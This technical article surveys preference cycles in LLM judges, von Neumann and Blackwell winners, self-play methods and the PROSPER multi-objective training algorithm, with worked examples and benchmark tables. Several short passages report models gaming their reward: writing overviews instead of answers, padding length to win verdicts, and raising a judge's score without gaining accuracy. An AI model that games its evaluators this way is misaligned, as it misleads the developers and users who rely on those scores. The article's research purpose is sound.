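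Much of the remaining problem comes from position bias, a judge's tendency to favour a response because of its place in the prompt. If a judge always picks the first response and sees the pairs (A, B), (B, C) and (C, A), it will choose A over B, B over C and C over A. These choices form a cycle, even though the judge has no preference about the texts. If the developer shows each pair in both orders, all three comparisons become ties.

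For the three closely matched models, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same verdicts on all three pairs whichever response came first on 217 prompts. Only one of these prompts produced a cycle. The other 22 cycles occurred on prompts where the order changed at least one verdict. Xu and colleagues take the one case as evidence that position bias isn't the only cause of cycles, but one case in 217 is weak support.

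A low rate of cycles doesn't show that a judge is good, because a judge that always prefers the longer text is transitive. GPT-3.5-Turbo was far more sensitive to order, yet had few strict cycles after averaging. Xu and colleagues suggest that other fixed biases, such as a preference for long answers, then decided the comparisons.

Changing the prompt did not reduce the number of strict cycles. Giving GPT-4-Turbo a checklist left it at 23. Asking the model to reason step by step made its verdicts more consistent across the two orders, but raised the number of strict cycles to 47. *ELSPR* (2025) also describes the gains from prompting as limited, and instead tries to remove non-transitive preferences from the data used to train judges.

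Averaged over all prompts, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences as a judge contained no cycle among the study's 20 models, which form 1,140 groups of three. One cycle appeared when the researchers used a single call with the answers in random order. The averaged win rates still didn't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. GPT-4-Turbo's answers tied with GPT-4o's, but they beat Claude 3 Opus's 72% of the time, while GPT-4o's did so 68% of the time.

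Zhang and colleagues measured cycles in a setting closer to fine-tuning, where all the responses come from one model. They took 100 held-out prompts from WildChecklists, a dataset that gives each prompt its own checklist of requirements, and generated sets of responses with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A Qwen3-14B judge compared pairs of responses in two ways. In joint judging, it received the whole checklist and gave one verdict per pair. In item-by-item judging, it gave a separate verdict for each requirement.

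With enough responses, both kinds of judging often produced cycles. Item-by-item judging reduced the number of cycles and of cases with no Condorcet winner, but did not eliminate either. This fits the two sources of cycles described earlier.

The comparison may understate how many prompts remain affected, because the item-by-item figures are averages over items. Suppose a checklist has five items, each with an independent 10% chance of a cycle. The average is 10%, but 41% of prompts would have a cycle on at least one item. A training method that uses every item has to handle the cycles in all of those prompts.

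A rise in cycles with the number of responses also does not show that the judge's underlying preferences are cyclic, since coin tosses produce the same rise. Zhang and colleagues reduce the noise in their judge's scores by averaging five queries and both orders, but responses from a single model can be so similar that small errors still reverse a verdict. Suppose A truly beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 55% and A beats C 60%. These preferences are transitive, but one independent vote per pair produces a cycle 24% of the time. With 101 votes per pair, cycles appear about 4% of the time.

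A developer can test whether a cycle is real by showing each pair in both orders, repeating the comparisons, and checking whether the cycle persists. For a whole dataset, the developer can compare the observed number of cycles with the number that a transitive model would produce with the same amount of noise.

### When a cycle among weak responses matters

Depending on how the developer trains the model, a cycle can change which response training favours, even when a response outside the cycle beats everything in it. Suppose we add a response G to the earlier 90%, 60% and 60% cycle between A, B and C, and G beats each of them 55% of the time. G is the Condorcet winner, but on balanced data it wins 55% of its comparisons while A wins 58%, so a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks A first.

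If G beat each of the others 70% of the time, A would win only 53% of its comparisons and G would rank first. In this example, the reward model correctly ranks G first whenever G's win rate is above 57.5%. Cycles among weak responses are therefore most harmful when the best response is only slightly better than the rest.

The effect of a cycle also depends on which responses the model can already write. Early in training it may almost never produce G, so new comparisons mostly involve A, B and C, and the model may move around the cycle. Once it produces G regularly, direct comparisons favour G over all three. A strong model rarely writes the weak responses, so a cycle among them has little effect on new data, but the old comparisons can still distort a reward model trained on them.

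## What is the best policy when preferences are cyclic?

When one response beats all the others, as G does, the best policy is to give that response every time. Without G, the 90%, 60% and 60% cycle remains. A policy that always gives the same response then loses to one of the others at least 60% of the time, but a policy that randomises among A, B and C can lower that worst-case rate.

### The von Neumann winner

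Write P(π beats π') for the chance that a response drawn from policy π beats one drawn from policy π', counting a comparison between identical responses as half a win. A von Neumann winner solves

maximise over π: min over π' of P(π beats π').

This is a game between a learner, who picks π, and an opponent, who picks π'. It is zero-sum because one player's win is the other's loss, and symmetric because both choose from the same responses. Social choice theorists call the solution a maximal lottery, and Halpern and colleagues trace it to Kreweras in 1965.

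The minimax theorem applies here too, because the win rate is linear in each player's probabilities. Whichever player moves second can copy the other's policy and win at least half the time. The learner's best guaranteed win rate is therefore at most one half if it moves first and at least one half if it moves second. The theorem makes these two values equal, so some policy wins at least half the time against every rival, whatever cycles the preferences contain.

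In the example, let a, b and c be the probabilities of A, B and C. The policy's win rates against the three responses are

- against A: 0.5a + 0.1b + 0.6c
- against B: 0.9a + 0.5b + 0.4c
- against C: 0.4a + 0.6b + 0.5c

All three win rates equal 0.5 when a = 1/6, b = 1/6 and c = 2/3. C gets the largest share because only B beats it, and an opponent who chooses B risks meeting A, which beats B 90% of the time. The Bradley–Terry fit put A first, and the policy trained on it usually loses to a rival that always gives C. The von Neumann winner beats that rival half the time.

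No policy can beat the von Neumann winner, but some may tie with it, as all three responses do here.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) explains that the von Neumann winner puts all its probability on the Condorcet winner if one exists. In the earlier example, it therefore always gives G, while the Bradley–Terry fit ranks A first.

Duplicate responses don't affect the von Neumann winner either. Suppose the data contain five identical copies of C. On average, B wins 52% of its comparisons, C 50% and A 48%, so a Bradley–Terry fit on balanced data ranks B first. The von Neumann winner still gives A and B one sixth each and divides the remaining two thirds among the copies. Halpern and colleagues warn that this holds only for exact copies. If one copy beats the others 50.1% of the time, it receives the whole two thirds.

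Small changes in the win rates can also shift the probabilities a lot. If B beats C 51% of the time instead of 60%, the policy gives C 78%, B 20% and A 2%. At 49%, C beats both rivals and gets all the probability. The policy's worst win rate is much more stable than the policy itself. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) proves that if every estimated win rate is within ε of the truth, the resulting policy's worst win rate is at most 2ε below one half.

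*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends the von Neumann winner for language models because of its fairness properties as a voting rule. Halpern and colleagues describe another argument for it, based on people's average utility. Suppose each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with sharpness η. For large η, the von Neumann winner's worst-case distortion (the best possible average utility divided by the average utility achieved) is about η/2, and no rule given one anonymous comparison per person can do better. Maximising a Bradley–Terry reward without a KL penalty has a worst-case distortion of at least about η.

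### Computing it by self-play

With a short list of responses, a linear program finds the exact solution in polynomial time, as *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes. A language model can write far too many responses for that, so researchers use self-play, in which the model competes against its own current version. In the method of Wu and colleagues, the model generates responses, a preference model estimates how often each one beats the current policy π_t, and training aims for

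π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)·exp(s·P(y beats π_t)),

where s is the step size. The sum that normalises these probabilities is too large to compute. Wu and colleagues approximate its logarithm by s/2, which amounts to training log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) towards s·(P(y beats π_t) − ½). A response becomes more likely if it wins more than half the time.

With suitably small steps, the average of the policies approaches the von Neumann winner, though the individual policies may keep circling. The models that moved from A to C to B in full jumps would average to equal thirds, which is not the von Neumann winner because A beats that mixture 60% of the time.

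Each exact update also produces a policy that beats the one before it, but so did every jump in that circle.

Deploying an average of many models is awkward, so researchers want the last policy to converge as well. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that it does under a modified update, provided that some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. The three-response cycle meets this condition, but a language model can always write some response that loses to the equilibrium policy, and the equilibrium policy gives such a response probability zero.

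A KL penalty on both players also makes the equilibrium unique, but changes it. With a penalty strength of 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the equilibrium in the example is about 39% A, 13% B and 48% C. The strongest rival, C, beats this policy 53% of the time.

Self-play has produced good models. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites a summarisation experiment in which a model trained with Nash learning from human feedback, an early self-play method, beat the same model trained with RLHF in 59.8% of comparisons. Wu and colleagues raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4-Turbo by over 11 points, to 28.5%, using a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters.

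These results don't show that the methods handle cycles. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the practical version of another method, Direct Nash Optimization. Llama 3.1 8B, trained with their version, improved from 31.7% to 45.3% against GPT-4o in three rounds. But GPT-4o also supplied model answers, rated the training responses and judged the test. It rated all the responses to a prompt from 0 to 6 in a single query, so the training data couldn't contain a cycle. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that this version loses the theoretical guarantees and that they didn't test cyclic preferences.

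Self-play is also limited to learning about responses that the model already writes. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) therefore adds a second policy that searches for informative responses.

### Why several objectives break the minimax theorem

A von Neumann winner on overall preferences can ignore an objective. Bhatia and colleagues give the example of two driving policies, one comfortable and one fast. If 60% of people prefer the comfortable one overall, the von Neumann winner always drives that way, however slow it is. Ideally a policy would win at least half its comparisons on comfort and at least half on speed, but such a policy may not exist.

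In the extreme case, the comfortable policy always wins on comfort and the fast one always wins on speed. If the learner drives comfortably with probability p, its win rates are:

| Opponent | Comfort | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable | p/2 | 1 − p/2 |
| Fast | (1 + p)/2 | (1 − p)/2 |

A learner who moves first faces whichever opponent lowers its win rate more, so its lowest win rate is the smaller of p/2 and (1 − p)/2. This is at most 0.25, reached at p = 0.5. A learner who moves second can copy the opponent and secure a win rate of 0.5 on both objectives. The minimax theorem therefore fails, because the order of play matters.

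The theorem requires a payoff that is convex in the opponent's probabilities, but the lowest of several win rates is concave. In the example, the comfortable opponent lowers the learner's win rate on comfort, and the fast opponent lowers it on speed. An equal mixture of the two weakens both effects, and a learner with p = 0.5 wins half the time on each objective. An opponent that has to announce a mixture first therefore loses its advantage.

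The two values become equal again if the opponent can randomise over pairs of a rival and an objective. Suppose the opponent chooses "comfortable, judged on comfort" half the time and "fast, judged on speed" the other half. This holds every learner to an average of 0.25, even if the opponent moves first. But the game is no longer symmetric, so the learner can't match the opponent by copying it.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing self-play methods don't extend directly to several objectives. Any policy that plays against itself ties on every objective, so a policy that always drives comfortably would look as balanced as the even mixture.

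In Blackwell's repeated game, the learner can respond to earlier rounds and bring its average win rates to 0.5 on both objectives. A developer who releases one fixed policy can't do this, so the relevant guarantee is 0.25.

### The Blackwell winner

Bhatia and colleagues define a best policy for this situation. The developer chooses a target set S of acceptable vectors of win probabilities. Let P(π, π') be the vector of π's win rates against π', with one entry per objective. A Blackwell winner solves

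minimise over π: max over π' of dist(P(π, π'), S).

The best policy is the Blackwell winner, which stays as close as possible to the target set against its worst opponent. With a single objective and a target of at least one half, this is the von Neumann winner. The driving example has two objectives, each with a target of one half, and measures distance by the largest shortfall. The Blackwell winner there is the even mixture, which misses the target by 0.25. Always driving comfortably misses by 0.5, because the fast rival wins every comparison on speed.

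A Blackwell winner always exists because the worst-case distance is a continuous function of the policy's probabilities, which form a closed and bounded set. If S is convex, finding the winner is a convex problem. Against a fixed opponent, the win rates are linear in π, so their distance from S is convex in π, and the maximum of these distances over all opponents is also convex. The distance is convex in the opponent's probabilities too, so the worst opponent can always be a single response, and with d responses it is enough to check d opponents. These results don't require the minimax theorem.

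Weighted sums don't always lead to the Blackwell winner. If comfort has weight w and speed has weight 1 − w in the driving example, the comfortable policy beats the fast one at a combined rate of w. The von Neumann winner is therefore the comfortable policy when w is above one half and the fast policy when w is below it. At exactly one half, every mixture ties. A KL penalty would break the tie by returning the reference policy, which is the even mixture only if the developer started from that mixture. Conversely, a target set can reproduce any weighted sum if it is defined as the vectors whose weighted sum is at least one half.

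Bhatia and colleagues also show that about d²k/ε² random comparisons are enough to come within ε of the best possible distance, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. Here d is the number of responses, k is the number of objectives, and distance is measured by the largest shortfall. There are on the order of d²k win rates to estimate, and each takes about 1/ε² comparisons. Leaving out the constant and logarithmic factors, with five objectives and an error of 0.05, five responses require 50,000 comparisons and 100 responses require 20 million. A matching lower bound shows that no method can do much better in the worst case, so a language model can't learn its Blackwell winner by treating every response separately.

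### A rival policy instead of weights alone

The Blackwell winner resembles the max-min policy of MaxMin-RLHF, but its adversary has more power. Leaving out the KL penalty, the two goals are

MaxMin-RLHF: maximise over π: min over w of Σ_k w_k·r_k(π),

Blackwell winner: maximise over π: min over w and π' of Σ_k w_k·P_k(π beats π').

Here r_k(π) is the policy's average reward on objective k, and P_k is the win rate on that objective. The second formula applies when every objective has the same target of at least one half and distance is the largest shortfall. Zhang and colleagues show that the exact target then makes no difference.

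In MaxMin-RLHF, the adversary can only change the weights on the policy's scores. With a single objective there is only one score to weight, so in the 90%, 60% and 60% cycle the learner maximises the fitted reward by choosing A. The Blackwell adversary can respond with C, so the learner has to randomise.

A stronger adversary can also make every policy look bad, so Zhang and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the adversary close to a reference policy.

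The choice of target set still matters. In the driving example, the learner's worst win rates on comfort and speed always add up to 0.5, and the target set determines how to split that total. Targets of 0.4 for comfort and 0.2 for speed lead to 70% comfortable driving, with a shortfall of 0.05 on each. With targets of 0.2 for both, any share of comfortable driving from 40% to 60% gives a Blackwell winner. A low threshold causes the same ambiguity in projection MOPO.

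### The driving study

Bhatia and colleagues tested the idea with simulated cars. They programmed five driving policies, including a cautious one, a fast one and an opportunistic one that moved ahead of other cars. Fifty people compared all ten pairs on five objectives: less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to crash. They also said which car they would rather ride in.

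The overall preferences had no cycle at the top. The cautious policy beat each of the other four, so it was the von Neumann winner. It also won under all nine sets of weights that the researchers tried. But it seemed quicker than the fast policy to only 11% of people, too few for either of the two target sets that the researchers had fixed in advance. The Blackwell winners therefore mixed several policies, drawing a new one every 18 time steps. A second group of 41 people compared these mixtures with the original five:

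| | First Blackwell winner | Second Blackwell winner |
|---|---|---|
| Target win rates | At least 40% on crash risk, 20% on quickness and 30% on the rest | At least 25% on each; aggression and crash risk add up to at least 90% |
| Cautious driving | 30% | 31% |
| Opportunistic driving | 31% | 65% |
| Other policies | 39% | 4% |
| Preferred to the cautious policy by | 29% | 66% |

The second Blackwell winner beat the von Neumann winner, with a one-sided p-value of 0.03. The first lost, with 71% preferring the cautious policy. The hypothesis needed only one of the two mixtures to win, so a standard correction for two attempts would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.025. The second winner's p-value is slightly above that.

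The first target set was also too easy to meet. According to the first group's answers, the policy of always driving opportunistically would have met it against all five policies, so it was a Blackwell winner too. In the second group, 61% preferred always driving opportunistically to the mixture that the researchers tested. The poor result may therefore come from an arbitrary choice among policies that all met the target.

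The second mixture's success is harder to explain within the theory, which assumes that a mixture's win rate on each objective is the average of its components' win rates. If overall preferences also followed this rule, the second mixture would have beaten the cautious policy about 42% of the time, not 66%. Bhatia and colleagues expected overall preferences to break the rule, and proposed separate objectives partly for that reason. But in their data the rule also fails on the separate objectives. It predicts that 44% of people would find each mixture more conservative than the cautious policy. The actual figures were 71% for the second mixture and 20% for the first.

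One likely reason is that people watched a car switch between driving styles during a single trip and judged the combined behaviour. With a chatbot that randomises, the user usually sees only one response. Its win rate is then, by definition, the average of the win rates of the responses it might draw, so no mixture can beat a Condorcet winner in overall comparisons. For a language model, the reason to prefer a Blackwell winner in such a case would be that it protects the separate objectives.

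## Can that policy be trained in a language model?

Bhatia and colleagues could check a policy against all five of their driving policies, but a language model has too many possible responses for such a search. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang and colleagues change the definition to make the search manageable. They call the resulting policy the Maximum Entropy Blackwell Winner and train it with an algorithm called PROSPER.

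### Keeping the rival near the reference policy

The new policy solves

maximise over π: min over w and π' of E_x[ Σ_k w_k(x)·P_k(π beats π' | x) + β·KL(π'(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ].

For each prompt x, the adversary chooses a rival policy π' and weights on the objectives. The objectives and their number can vary by prompt. The KL penalty has a plus sign because the adversary minimizes the total, and moving the rival away from the reference policy increases it. The penalty restrains only the rival, unlike in ordinary RLHF, where it restrains the policy being trained.

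As β approaches 0, the solution approaches the Blackwell winner with the same target on every objective. When β is very large, the rival is the reference policy. The table shows intermediate cases for the 90%, 60% and 60% cycle, with one objective and a uniform reference policy.

| β | A | B | C | Win rate against the strongest single response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 17% | 17% | 67% | 50.0% |
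| 0.01 | 19% | 14% | 67% | 49.5% |
| 0.1 | 38% | 0% | 62% | 46.2% |
| 0.5 or more | 100% | 0% | 0% | 40.0% |

At β = 0.5 the method always gives A, as the Bradley–Terry fit did, even though C beats A. How well the method handles cycles therefore depends on β, whose value Zhang and colleagues don't include in their tables of training settings.

The penalty also limits how much a rare rival can lower a policy's value. Suppose a policy wins 60% of the time against everything except one response, which always beats it, and the reference model writes that response once in 1,000 attempts. With β = 0.1, the policy's value falls only from 0.60 to 0.57. The method therefore protects mainly against rivals that the reference model would plausibly write.

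### From three players to one

The game has a policy, a set of weights and a rival. PROSPER removes the last two by solving for them, starting with the rival. With π and w fixed, the best rival has the same closed form as the KL-penalised policy in RLHF:

π'(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(−Σ_k w_k(x)·P_k(π beats y | x)/β).

If the policy always gives A in the cycle and β = 0.1, this rival gives C 73% of the time, A 27% and B less than 1%. Substituting the formula into the objective gives −β·log Z, a soft minimum of the policy's win rates, where Z is the average of the exponential over the reference policy's responses. For the policy that always gives A, this soft minimum is 0.48, between the lowest win rate of 0.40 and the average of 0.60.

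As in max-min training, the adversary does no worse by putting all its weight on the worst objective. For each prompt, PROSPER therefore computes −β·log Z_k for every objective k and keeps the lowest value. The policy still moves first and the adversary second, as in the original game, so it doesn't matter that the minimax theorem fails.

Only the policy remains. The function it has to maximise is concave in the policy's probabilities, so an algorithm can climb it without getting stuck at a merely local peak. The slope for a response z is

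g(z) = the average of P_k(z beats y) over the rival's responses y,

where k is now the worst objective. In other words, a response gets credit for how often it beats the rival where the policy is doing worst. If the policy gives A almost every time, g is 0.53 for C, 0.47 for B and 0.43 for A. Mirror descent, a standard method for this kind of problem, then updates the policy by

π_{t+1}(z) ∝ π_t(z)·exp(η·g(z)),

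with step size η. This has the same form as the self-play update, except that the opponent is the adversary's rival and not a copy of the current policy.

As usual, nobody can compute the sum that normalises these probabilities, but it cancels when we compare two responses. PROSPER samples z from the current policy and z' from the reference policy, and trains the network to minimise the square of

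(1/η)·[log(π(z)/π_t(z)) − log(π(z')/π_t(z'))] − [g(z) − g(z')].

This regression step comes from REBEL, a method by Gao and colleagues. Developers never have to train a second network as the rival.

They do have to estimate g from samples. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues used two responses from the current policy and two from the reference policy for each estimate. The rival in each estimate is therefore a reweighting of just two reference responses, so the procedure is much more limited than a search for the strongest opponent.

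### What the guarantee requires

Write V(π) for the policy's payoff against its worst adversary, and π* for a policy with the highest V. Theorem 4.2 states that after T rounds at least one of the trained policies, π̂, satisfies

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ O(√(1/T) + √(C·ε)).

Here ε bounds the average squared error of the regression in every round. The coverage term C is the largest value of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), so it measures how much more likely the best policy can be than the reference policy to give a particular response.

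C can be enormous for a language model. If a single text is the Condorcet winner, the best policy may produce it every time, while the reference model may have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of producing it word for word. Even if C is only 1,000, keeping the second term, which is √(10·C·ε) in the proof, below 0.05 requires an ε below 0.00000025, or a typical error below 0.0005 in the difference between two win rates. But the proof also works if any other policy replaces π*, so PROSPER can still compete with a slightly worse policy that the reference model covers well.

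The proof of the first term assumes that training starts from a policy that makes every possible text equally likely, whereas PROSPER starts from the reference policy. This gap is easy to close, and doing so improves the bound by replacing the logarithm of the number of possible texts with at most log C. The first term is then 2A·√(log C/T), where A limits how far one response's g, including errors, can differ from the policy's average. With A = 0.5 and C = 1,000, bringing this term below 0.05 takes about 2,800 rounds. The experiments ran two rounds, for which the term is 1.9. That is too large to guarantee anything, because V can't vary by more than 1.

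So the theorem supports the direction of each update but provides no useful information about the models that Zhang and colleagues trained. It also uses ε to cover everything that can go wrong in the network. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* lists guarantees of this kind for non-convex networks as an open problem.

### Training on checklists

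The training data come from earlier work on checklists by Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. Their method, reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), works as follows:

1. Small models write answers of varying quality to a prompt. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, lists the ways an answer could fail, turns them into yes/no questions and gives each an importance from 0 to 100.
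2. The trained model writes two responses. The larger model scores each one on every item from 0 to 100, averaging 25 attempts. For items that code can check, such as whether a word appears, a program's result counts for half the score.
3. The scores are combined in a weighted average, and DPO trains the model on the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item.

In early tests, models learned to write an overview of an answer instead of the answer. The researchers then added one item to every checklist, on whether the response addresses the request directly and in a suitable tone.

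RLCF improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all five benchmarks tested, including a rise from 78.1 to 84.1 on InFoBench, which measures how many of a prompt's requirements an answer meets. Training with Skywork, an existing reward model, gave better results than RLCF on the two general chat benchmarks but worse results on strict formatting. Because RLCF scores each response alone and adds up the scores, it always produces a transitive order.

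Zhang and colleagues took the same 130,000 prompts and checklists, treated each checklist item as an objective, and fine-tuned the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. Qwen3-14B was again the judge and compared pairs of responses item by item. PROSPER trained only on the 15% to 17% of these pairs with the largest gaps in g.

### Which part of the method helped?

Two simplified versions show what each part contributes. The joint version uses one verdict on the whole checklist but keeps the adversarial rival. The fixed-rival version uses the worst of the verdicts on individual items but compares responses only with the reference policy. The table gives the 7B results. GPT-5-mini judged the responses for Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, and the last column averages five other tests, mostly of knowledge and common sense.

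| Model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42.4 | 37.1 | 25.32 | 72.55 |
| RLCF, rebuilt | 42.5 | 41.4 | 17.24 | 71.30 |
| RLCF, released model | 42.2 | 42.3 | 28.08 | 71.67 |
| PROSPER, joint verdict | 44.2 | 55.3 | 38.21 | 71.69 |
| PROSPER, fixed rival | 47.6 | 51.2 | 33.64 | 72.32 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 55.4 | 37.61 | 71.70 |

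PROSPER clearly beats RLCF on both chat benchmarks. The rebuilt RLCF, which uses the same regression step as PROSPER, is a weak baseline on length-corrected AlpacaEval, where the released RLCF model scores almost 11 points higher. PROSPER still leads the released model by 9.5 points.

The rival matters most when preferences are cyclic, because win rates against a fixed policy always imply a transitive order. The fixed-rival version achieves 76% of PROSPER's gain on Arena-Hard and 77% on AlpacaEval. For the 3B model, the figures are 83% and 91%, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on handling cycles. The fixed-rival version resembles constrained preference optimisation, except that *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) sets tunable thresholds for the secondary objectives, whereas PROSPER picks the worst objective.

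Separate judgements have a less consistent effect. At 7B, they add 5 points on Arena-Hard, but on AlpacaEval one joint verdict does as well, or slightly better after correcting for length. At 3B, the joint version barely improves on the original model's AlpacaEval score (24.7 against 24.1), and its length-controlled score drops from 12.79 to 7.4. PROSPER scores 35.8 and 20.94 on the same two measures. Perhaps the smaller model more easily learns to exploit a general verdict by writing longer answers.

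Neither comparison isolates the effect of the worst-item rule. Isolating it would require a version that keeps the pairwise judge and separate items but replaces the minimum with a plain average, and Zhang and colleagues don't report one. RLCF averages across items, but it also scores responses one at a time instead of in pairs.

Small differences in the table mean little. Arena-Hard has about 500 prompts and AlpacaEval has 805, so each score has a standard error of roughly 2 points, and the training settings list a single random seed. Arena-Hard, where separate judgements helped the 7B model, also isn't an independent test, because Zhang and colleagues used its results to choose the share of pairs to keep.

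The average on the other tests fell by 0.85 points, though knowledge scores hardly changed. The losses came from TruthfulQA (68.42 to 65.97), which tests for common misconceptions, and IFEval (71.16 to 69.50), which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions. The fall on IFEval is surprising because the method trains on checklists of instructions, and the fixed-rival version improved to 73.75 on the same test.

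### What counts as the worst item?

PROSPER looks for the item on which a policy does worst against the reference policy, which may not be the item the policy fails most often. If every response fails an item equally badly, all the comparisons are ties and the win rate is 50%. In the first round the policy is the reference policy, and its true average win rate is 50% on every item, so the choice of worst item depends on which few responses the model happened to write and how much they differ.

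Ties cause another problem later. Suppose the policy has improved to 60% or more on every item except one that all responses satisfy, such as being in English. That item stays at 50%, so it becomes the worst item but gives the policy nothing to learn. The filter for large gaps will usually discard such a prompt, even if the policy could still improve on the other items.

Noise also affects which item is chosen. If a model does equally well on five items and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1, the lowest estimate will be about 0.12 too low on average, and which item it belongs to will be random. PROSPER also ignores the importance scores that come with the checklists, so a trivial item can determine the whole update for a prompt.

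The judge's scale adds a subtler bias. The judge rates each comparison from 0 (much worse) to 4 (much better), and Zhang and colleagues rescale the average to between 0 and 1. A tie still means 0.5, but the distance from 0.5 depends on how extreme the judge's ratings are. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found large differences of this kind between checklist items when a judge scores responses one at a time. With PROSPER, an item that draws extreme ratings will look worst more often.

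Equalising the items isn't an easy remedy. When Fan and colleagues used the correct answers to give every item the same average gap between success and failure, a Mistral-7B judge ranked 70.3% of response sets perfectly, down from 75.3%, partly because stretching a small gap also magnifies its noise. Limiting extreme score differences worked better than equalising the gaps.

Other methods also emphasize weak items, but less strongly or more selectively. *Focal Reward* (2026) gives more weight to items that responses satisfy less fully, without dropping the rest. *CompoWorld* (2026) does something similar for agents, and its model scored about 0.76 late in training, compared with 0.67 without the extra weight. Both methods measure how well responses satisfy an item, so they can detect an item that every response fails.

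A developer may also want some failures to be decisive. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that under a weighted sum, a response can make up for missing a critical item by satisfying easy ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) prevents this by setting the reward to zero if a response fails any essential item. This method, unlike PROSPER, requires someone to specify which items are essential. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) raises the broader concern that, even in single-objective games, an objective built around the worst opponent may be too pessimistic for fine-tuning. PROSPER's objective assumes the worst item as well as the worst opponent.

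### An adversary that doubts the judge

PROSPER's adversary can choose the item and the rival, but it cannot change the judge's verdicts. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a single objective and an adversary that can also change the preference model. Zhang and colleagues describe this as optimising against multiple judges. More exactly, the adversary picks the least favourable preference model among all those that fit the human comparisons almost as well as the best one.

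This pessimism can favour untested responses. Suppose labellers always pick y₁ over y₂, and nobody has compared either with y₃. Some preference model that fits the data has y₃ beating every other response, so without a KL penalty the cautious policy gives y₃ half the time, although there is no evidence that y₃ is any good. Gupta and colleagues therefore restrict the rival to responses that the data cover. They prove that the resulting policy beats any well-covered policy with probability at least one half minus an error, which grows with the disagreement among the plausible preference models.

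Their practical algorithm, P3O, uses the same closed form for the rival but replaces the soft minimum with an average win rate against a slowly changing mixture of past policies. The average is easier to estimate but is only an upper bound on the soft minimum. Zhang and colleagues' fixed-rival version borrows this step but keeps the reference policy as the opponent throughout and never changes the judge, so its results don't show how P3O itself would compare with PROSPER.

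P3O's own tests show why doubting the judge can help. On summarisation, Gemini 1.5 Flash preferred its outputs to those of DPO, REINFORCE (a standard reinforcement learning method) and an earlier self-play method 63% to 66% of the time. The other methods produced much longer summaries than people had written, while P3O's were close in length to those labellers preferred. On a helpfulness task, P3O lost to the self-play method 67% of the time, but that method's answers were nearly 50% longer. P3O did much better when the judge also had to value brevity.

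PROSPER has no comparable protection. Qwen3-14B supplied its training signal and also judged the held-out comparisons, in which PROSPER beat the original model about three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini is a separate check, but two language models can make the same mistakes, and the evaluation included no human raters. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), self-play raised the score a 4B model received from its judge to 0.91, while the model's accuracy stayed at about 0.30. Even a panel that required three judges to agree accepted 55% of the resulting wrong answers.

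Using several judges may still help if the developer takes their disagreements into account. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) found that averaging the judges' scores didn't beat the best single judge, but giving confident judges more weight and dropping responses on which the judges disagreed did. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes a preference game whose players are cautious about both opponents and evaluators, which is close to combining PROSPER's adversary with that of Gupta and colleagues.

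More judges would add to an already large amount of computation. To choose the worst item, PROSPER compares two current responses with two reference responses on every item, and the judge rates each pair ten times. A checklist of five items therefore takes 200 judge calls per prompt before any training pair gets its own score. For each model, judging took about 50 hours per round on 16 H100 processors, while updating the policy took 3 hours on 8. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of judge calls by asking only about the most informative items. Their method assumes that all the items measure one underlying quality, which rules out the conflicts between objectives that PROSPER is meant to handle.
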